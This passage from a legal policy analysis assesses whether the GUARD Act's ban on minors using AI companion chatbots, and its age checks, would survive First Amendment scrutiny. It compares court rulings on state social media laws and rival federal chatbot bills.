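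A challenger can avoid part of the problem by seeking protection only for particular companies. In April 2025 the Fifth Circuit overturned a broad injunction against Mississippi's law because the trial judge had not made the comparison that *Moody* requires. NetChoice then brought a narrower challenge for named members and won a second injunction in June, but the appeals court soon suspended it. Even a successful challenge may protect only those who brought it. The Fifth Circuit said in the Texas case that Pitman had probably gone too far by blocking the law for everyone, and Ritz would have limited relief in Ohio to NetChoice, its members and their users. A small company outside NetChoice might still have to comply or bring its own case.

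Users can sue on their own behalf, as the students did in Texas, so a court could not say they were asserting someone else's rights. But Ritz noted that people who want to speak anonymously may have to give up their anonymity to defend it in court. Two of the Texas students are identified only by their initials, as federal rules provide for minors. An adult challenging an age check would normally need the judge's permission to do the same.

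## How the First Amendment tests would apply to the bill

If Congress passed the reported text, an AI companion company would probably sue before the age checks took effect. If the judge decided that a chatbot's replies are not speech, the government might need only a rational reason for the bill, and the deaths of several teenagers would provide one. If the judge decided that they are speech, the outcome would depend on whether the bill defines a companion by its content, how strong the evidence of harm is, and whether Congress could protect minors with a narrower law.

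Around the time of the committee vote, three think tanks predicted that the bill would fail First Amendment tests. Huddleston and Londoño wrote for Cato that it was "almost certainly" unconstitutional. R Street's *The GUARD Act Undermines the First Amendment and Parental Choice* and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The GUARD Act dis-GUARDs the First Amendment and competition* both conclude that it violates the First Amendment. Both organisations favour free markets and limited regulation. All three think tanks analysed the bill as introduced, so some of their arguments no longer apply.

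### Whether the definition depends on content

CEI quotes Corbin Barthold, a lawyer at TechFreedom, who argues that AI companion bills are content-based because they keep minors from conversations that legislators consider too intimate, manipulative or persuasive. His colleague Andy Jung makes a similar argument, which R Street adopts.

The reported text gives them good grounds. Suppose one chatbot tells a 16-year-old every afternoon that it has missed her, and another drills her on French verbs. The first is probably a companion and the second is not, and an official could tell them apart only by what they say. The part of the definition about emotional disclosures also depends on what the user says. A chatbot can meet the other part by presenting itself as a fictional character, which again depends on what it says.

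The government could answer that a law is not content-based merely because someone has to read the speech to apply it. In *City of Austin v. Reagan National Advertising* (2022), the Supreme Court treated a city's stricter rules for billboards advertising something located elsewhere as content-neutral. An inspector had to read the sign, but only to find out whether it referred to something on the site. The government would say that the GUARD Act likewise applies in the same way whether a companion talks about football, algebra or God, because Congress is concerned about the simulated relationship, not the subject matter.

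This is the sponsors' best argument for an easier test, and Florida has had some success with a related argument. Its social media law bars children under 14 from having accounts on platforms with "addictive features" and requires a parent's consent at 14 or 15, according to MediaPost's *Florida Can Enforce Social Media Restrictions*. Judge Elizabeth Branch wrote for the Eleventh Circuit majority that the law "simply prevents them from creating accounts" on such platforms, WUSF (2025) reported.

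An inspector can check whether a platform has endless scrolling or autoplay without reading any posts, but would usually have to read a companion chatbot's words to judge whether it expresses affection. Congress could have defined companions by features such as long-term memory, unprompted notifications or rewards for daily use. That definition would have been easier to defend as a rule about design.

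The findings in the U.S. Senate's reported text make the bill harder for the government to defend. A law can be content-based because of its purpose as well as its wording, and the findings say that companions can spread "harmful or sexually explicit content" and "manipulate emotions and influence behavior". The first concern is plainly about what chatbots say. A court would probably find the definition content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

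One way the government might still get intermediate scrutiny for at least part of the law is to argue that the bill regulates a commercial transaction, as the Fifth Circuit reasoned about app stores. Georgia's attorney general told the Eleventh Circuit that this ruling also supported Georgia's social media law, according to MLex's *Georgia says state social media parental consent law bolstered by Texas win* (2026). Georgia later won, but on a different ground.

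The other is *Paxton*, in which the Supreme Court upheld an age check. Some companion apps mainly offer sexual role-play, and much of their output may be obscene for minors. An age check on those apps would closely resemble the one in *Paxton*. The Court's reasoning would not extend to a companion that discusses homework and loneliness, because minors have a right to hear about both.

### What the government would have to prove

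The courts have long accepted that protecting children can be a compelling interest. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court said this interest includes their psychological as well as physical well-being, although it struck down the federal ban on indecent telephone messages. The GUARD Act's finding of a compelling interest therefore adds little legally. The finding cites no studies, and a judge would want evidence that AI companions harm children.

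The amount of evidence the government needs depends on the test. In *Brown*, the video-game case, the Court applied strict scrutiny and held that the state bore the risk of uncertainty and that ambiguous proof was not enough. Judges defer more to Congress under intermediate scrutiny. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1997), the Court upheld rules that made cable companies carry local television stations, because Congress had drawn reasonable inferences from substantial evidence about what would happen without the rules.

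Huddleston and Londoño argue that the harms are too poorly proven to establish an adequate government interest. Other opponents of the bill concede more. Ambrose writes for ITIF that child suicides, shootings and radicalisation "establish a clear need for effective chatbot regulations", and EFF accepts that some AI systems have had troubling interactions with vulnerable minors.

Barthold's version of the objection is stronger. He doubts that the government has a compelling interest in limiting minors to speech that legislators consider emotionally safe. The government would reply that it wants to prevent suicide and sexual grooming, an interest any judge would take seriously. But most conversations with companions involve neither, so banning them all goes much further than that aim requires. If the government's stated aim is instead to prevent emotional dependence on machines, the ban fits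 better, but the evidence is weaker and the interest is closer to the one Barthold doubts.

### What the lawsuits allege

The most serious allegations come from bereaved families, including Megan Garcia and Adam Raine's parents. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) describes Juliana Montoya, a Colorado girl who started using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year.

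Florida has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*, the state accuses the company of spurring young people to commit crimes and acts of violence, and wants a court to stop it from offering ChatGPT to minors. That ban would be wider than the GUARD Act's, which covers only companions. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) thinks the suit could guide other plaintiffs and show lawmakers which alleged problems to address.

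These are allegations, and Garcia settled before a jury could decide whether the chatbot caused her son's death. A transcript of a chatbot encouraging a child to hurt himself would still be stronger evidence than California had in *Brown*, because it can show what a particular chatbot told a particular child. The state's studies tried to link fictional violence to aggression in general.

Individual cases can't show how often AI companions do harm. Suppose 7 million American teenagers use them, and teenagers die by suicide at an illustrative rate of 7 per 100,000 a year. About 490 of those users would die by suicide each year even if companions had no effect. Some would have talked to a companion shortly beforehand, and some of their parents would understandably blame it. To find out whether companions raise the risk, researchers would have to compare users with similar teenagers who don't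 use them.

### What the studies measure

Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and media, asked 1,060 people aged 13 to 17 about AI companions for a 2025 survey. One in three said they had used them for social interaction and relationships, including role-play, romance, emotional support and conversation practice, K-12 Dive reported. About a third of the teenagers who used companions found the conversations at least as satisfying as those with real friends, but 80% of users still spent more time with their friends.

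ITIF says most young people treat companions as a tool and do not confuse them with a friend. The survey is consistent with that claim, but a large minority of respondents use companions socially. The survey also covers only one point in time, so it can't show whether companions made teenagers lonelier or lonely teenagers sought them out.

An experiment can separate whether chatbot use causes loneliness or results from it, but the best-known one studied adults. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, by text or one of two kinds of voice, and to have personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones but tended to reduce emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day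 were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. The researchers set only a short daily minimum for use, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness instead of a cause.

The evidence of benefit has similar gaps. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, said Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. That would be an important benefit if true, but the students were adults, the results were self-reported, and the study had no comparison group.

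Huddleston and Londoño cite a Pew survey from February 2026 in which more than half of US teenagers said they used chatbots for help with schoolwork. R Street cites Pew's finding that more teenagers think chatbots have a good effect on their lives than a bad one. Both findings are about chatbots in general, so they would be stronger evidence against a ban on all chatbots, which neither text of the bill contains.

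A judge applying intermediate scrutiny could find enough evidence here to justify some protection for minors, especially if the government produced transcripts and expert testimony. Under strict scrutiny, the government would probably establish a compelling interest in preventing suicide and sexual exploitation. To justify banning every companion, it would need to prove that companionship with a chatbot is itself harmful to minors, which would be harder.

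### A ban without a parental exception

The parental-choice objection applies in full to the reported text. ITIF points out that a ban for everyone under 18 ignores the differences between a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old, and between one 16-year-old and another. EFF gives the example of a family who decide that an AI companion would help an isolated teenager practise talking to people. Huddleston and Londoño mention children with disabilities such as autism, who may find such practice especially useful. Neither text would let these parents give permission.

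In this respect the GUARD Act is stricter than the law the Court struck down in *Brown*. Parents in California could still buy violent games for their children, as parents in New York could buy the magazines in *Ginsberg*. Under the GUARD Act, a parent could try to pass the age check and then hand the phone to the child, and neither text would punish the parent. But the company must require an account from "each individual" who uses a companion, so it could not openly offer shared family accounts.

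Under strict scrutiny, a less restrictive alternative counts only if it would serve the government's purpose about as well, and the sponsors could reply that parental consent would not. A parent who tries a companion for ten minutes has little idea what it will say to a lonely child after six months. Judge Ritz's practical objections to Ohio's consent rule led him to vote against that law, but the government could use the same objections to defend a ban.

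That reply is persuasive for young children and for companions built around romance, but weak for a 17-year-old who wants to practise Spanish with a fictional café owner while a parent is nearby. Florida's law at least varies by age, with a ban below 14, parental consent required at 14 and 15, and no parental requirement from 16.

### Rival bills as less restrictive alternatives

Other members of Congress have proposed bills to protect minors without barring them from AI companions. A challenger would cite these bills, because Congress can't easily argue that nothing less than a ban would work while its own committees are considering alternatives.

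| Bill | What minors could use | What parents could do | Age check for adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act, reported text | Chatbots that are not companions | Nothing that would permit a companion | Required for companions |
| CHATBOT Act | Chatbots through a family account, or from 13 with a parent's consent | Set limits and read conversations | Not expressly required |
| SAFE KIDS Act | Chatbots whose makers have assessed the risks and added safeguards | Receive alerts if a child is at risk | None in the sponsor's summary |
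| CHAT Act 2.0 | Companions that avoid romantic, sexual and manipulative conversation | Use controls and receive alerts about suicidal thoughts | Required |

The CHATBOT Act has made the most progress. The Senate Commerce Committee approved it unanimously, according to the committee's *Cruz, Schatz’s CHATBOT Act Advances to the Senate Floor*. The bill would require companies to start minors on the most protective settings and make reasonable efforts to stop chatbots from showing them obscene material or materially assisting suicide. Children under 13 would need a family account to use an AI chatbot (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

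EFF opposes this bill too. It says companies would have to offer parents of teenagers a "full record" of their child's conversations, tools to analyse those conversations at scale, and alerts when the teenager tries to get round the controls. EFF thinks the stored conversations would attract hackers and people involved in lawsuits. It also objects to treating a high-school senior like a small child, since the government does not require a 17-year-old to get a parent's permission to borrow a library book.

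For some teenagers, the CHATBOT Act's monitoring could be worse than the GUARD Act's ban. Under the GUARD Act, a 16-year-old could ask an ordinary assistant whether her father's behaviour is abuse, but under the CHATBOT Act, her father might be able to read the question. The government could cite such cases to argue that the CHATBOT Act is not less restrictive than the GUARD Act.

Adults might also face age checks under the CHATBOT Act. The bill says it does not require them, but a company would have duties whenever it had reason to believe that a user was a minor, and EFF expects companies to start checking ages to protect themselves. Reason Foundation's *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech* says adults "would be required" to identify themselves, which presents a likely effect as a legal duty. Amy Bos of NetChoice said the bill "runs into protected rights", according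 to ArcaMax, a news syndication site. Her criticism would make it awkward for NetChoice to sue over the GUARD Act and offer the CHATBOT Act as the lawful alternative.

The SAFE KIDS Act, which Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff introduced in June, does more to change the chatbots themselves. It would require providers to assess risks before letting children use a chatbot and to undergo independent safety audits every year, according to Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026). It would also bar their chatbots from mimicking human emotions to isolate children or foster unhealthy dependence. This rule also regulates content, and "unhealthy" is vague, but it targets the harmful use of emotion and would leave other companions available.

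Senators Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced the CHAT Act 2.0 in July, with separate standards for educational, companion and health chatbots. News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026) reported that the bill would require usage limits, break reminders and referrals to crisis services. Minors would keep much more access than under the GUARD Act. But the bill also requires age verification, so it would do little for adults who object to being checked.

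The House has preferred a lighter approach, a package of online-safety bills that includes the SAFE BOTS provisions. As introduced, these provisions would require a chatbot to tell minors that it is not human, give them crisis-line details if they mention suicide, and suggest a break after three hours. If the package is as weak as several senators think, the government could fairly argue that it would protect children less than a ban would.

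Washington State's law goes beyond disclosures by requiring companies to take reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from producing sexually explicit content for minors or forming prolonged emotional relationships with them, according to K-12 Dive. Oregon has passed a similar law. These laws address much the same harm as the GUARD Act without requiring companies to bar minors. Researchers could also test whether the safeguards work by comparing teenagers in Washington and Oregon with those elsewhere. If the safeguards failed, Congress would have a much better case for a ban.

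The strongest alternative to banning AI companions for minors may be the GUARD Act's own criminal offences, which cover every chatbot, including the kind Adam Raine used, and do not require adults to show ID. The government could answer that a fine comes too late for the child and that chatbots are too unpredictable for companies to prevent every failure. A judge applying strict scrutiny would still ask why Congress did not try the offences, with required safeguards, before banning all companions for minors.

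### Where the two tests lead

The ban on minors would probably fail strict scrutiny. The government can show a compelling interest, but the ban covers many harmless conversations and Congress has plausible alternatives. If the ban failed, the age checks would fail too, because their purpose is to enforce it.

If a court upheld the ban, the age checks would be easier to defend, because a company can't exclude minors without somehow determining which users are minors. A challenger could still argue that Congress should have required companies to offer a method that doesn't reveal the user's name, such as a cryptographic proof.

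The checks on adults would probably survive intermediate scrutiny, as the Texas checks did in *Paxton*. R Street says the bill bars companies from relying on estimates of a user's age, but neither text expressly does so. The open-ended option in the reported text also makes the burden on adults lighter than R Street suggests.

The ban on minors would be a closer case even under intermediate scrutiny, the easier test. In *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), the Supreme Court assumed that intermediate scrutiny applied to a law that kept registered sex offenders off social media, and struck it down because it blocked far more speech than necessary. In *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), the Court applied the same test and struck down a Massachusetts law that closed the sidewalks around abortion clinics to most speakers, because the state had not seriously tried less intrusive ways to keep order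 there.

The GUARD Act is narrower than North Carolina's law. Minors could still use ordinary chatbots, social media and the rest of the internet, and a judge might reasonably think this leaves them enough ways to speak and learn. The government would probably win a challenge to the whole ban under this test, but it could lose a challenge brought by the maker of a language tutor or by a 17-year-old with a parent's support.

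| | Strict scrutiny | Intermediate scrutiny |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of harm | Strong enough for suicide and sexual exploitation; doubtful for companionship in general | Probably strong enough |
| Ban on minors | Probably fails | Probably survives in general, but may fail for some products |
| Age checks for adults | Fail if the ban fails | Probably survive |
| Effect of a less restrictive alternative | Can be enough to defeat the law | Matters only if the law burdens far more speech than necessary |

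Vagueness could make the bill vulnerable under either test. CEI complains that the bill's definition of a companion has no objective technical standard. CEI was quoting the old definition, but the new one is also unclear about whether one sympathetic exchange is enough to make a chatbot a companion. Two justices in *Brown* would have struck down California's law for imprecision alone. Congress could reduce the risk by clarifying that "sustained" applies to emotional interactions as well as relationships.

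If the government lost on the age checks, the severability clause would keep the bill's offences and notices in force. It also covers individual applications of a provision, so a court could let the government enforce the checks against sexual role-play apps but not against a language-tutoring chatbot.

A court could not easily save the age checks by removing only the section that bans minors, because the rule on frozen accounts would still lock teenagers out of their existing accounts. A judge who found the ban invalid would therefore have to block at least part of the age-check section too.

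### Is the bill "almost certainly" unconstitutional?

Cato's prediction was already too confident when Huddleston and Londoño made it on April 29. They relied on the Supreme Court's decisions about violent video games and the early internet. The video game decision, *Brown*, is a good precedent for them, but they did not mention *Paxton*, which ten months earlier had made the internet cases less useful to challengers. R Street did allow for an exception covering adult websites.

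The committee narrowed the age checks the next day, which removed one of the strongest arguments for striking the bill down. The main rulings since then, on the Ohio, Texas and Georgia laws, have also favoured the states.

The Ohio ruling is the strongest evidence against Cato's prediction, because Judge Clay upheld a content-based law under strict scrutiny. He wrote that the law "does not raise meaningful concerns about muting valuable protected discourse". Reason's *6th Circuit Backs Ban on Ohio Minors Using Social Media* (2026) treats that conclusion as hard to believe. A judge who thinks this about social media, where teenagers discuss politics, may see even less value in romantic role-play with a chatbot.

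But Ohio's law let parents give permission, and Clay relied on that. The legal blog internetcases says the court held that the law was narrowly tailored, but Clay was the only judge on the panel who took that view. The Texas and Georgia laws also let parents give permission. Florida's ban on accounts for children under 14 is closer to the GUARD Act's ban, but the GUARD Act's extends to 17-year-olds.

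Challengers have also had some successes, including in Nebraska. The judge there spared the parental dashboard, so parental tools look safer for Congress than limits on access. In Tennessee, a trial judge refused to block a social media law that requires age checks and parental consent, because NetChoice had not shown irreparable harm. In August the Sixth Circuit disagreed on that point in *NetChoice, LLC v. Skrmetti* (2026). Judge Batchelder, joined by Judge Ritz, wrote that a challenger need not wait until the harm is under way, particularly if the law deters people from speaking. A company could use that reasoning to seek an injunction during the 180 days before the GUARD Act took effect.

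If a court reaches the merits and applies strict scrutiny, the reported text is more likely than not to fail, mainly because its ban on minors has no parental exception. But a court might instead apply the less demanding test, or reject a facial challenge without deciding whether the age checks are constitutional, as the Eleventh Circuit did in the Georgia case.

Challengers would benefit from having more choice over where to sue than they have against state laws. A company that objects to a Texas statute usually has to sue in Texas, under Fifth Circuit precedent, but it can often challenge a federal statute in its home state, so many AI companies could sue in California. A win there might not help everyone, because in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) the Supreme Court held that federal judges generally cannot block a federal policy for people who are not part of the case.
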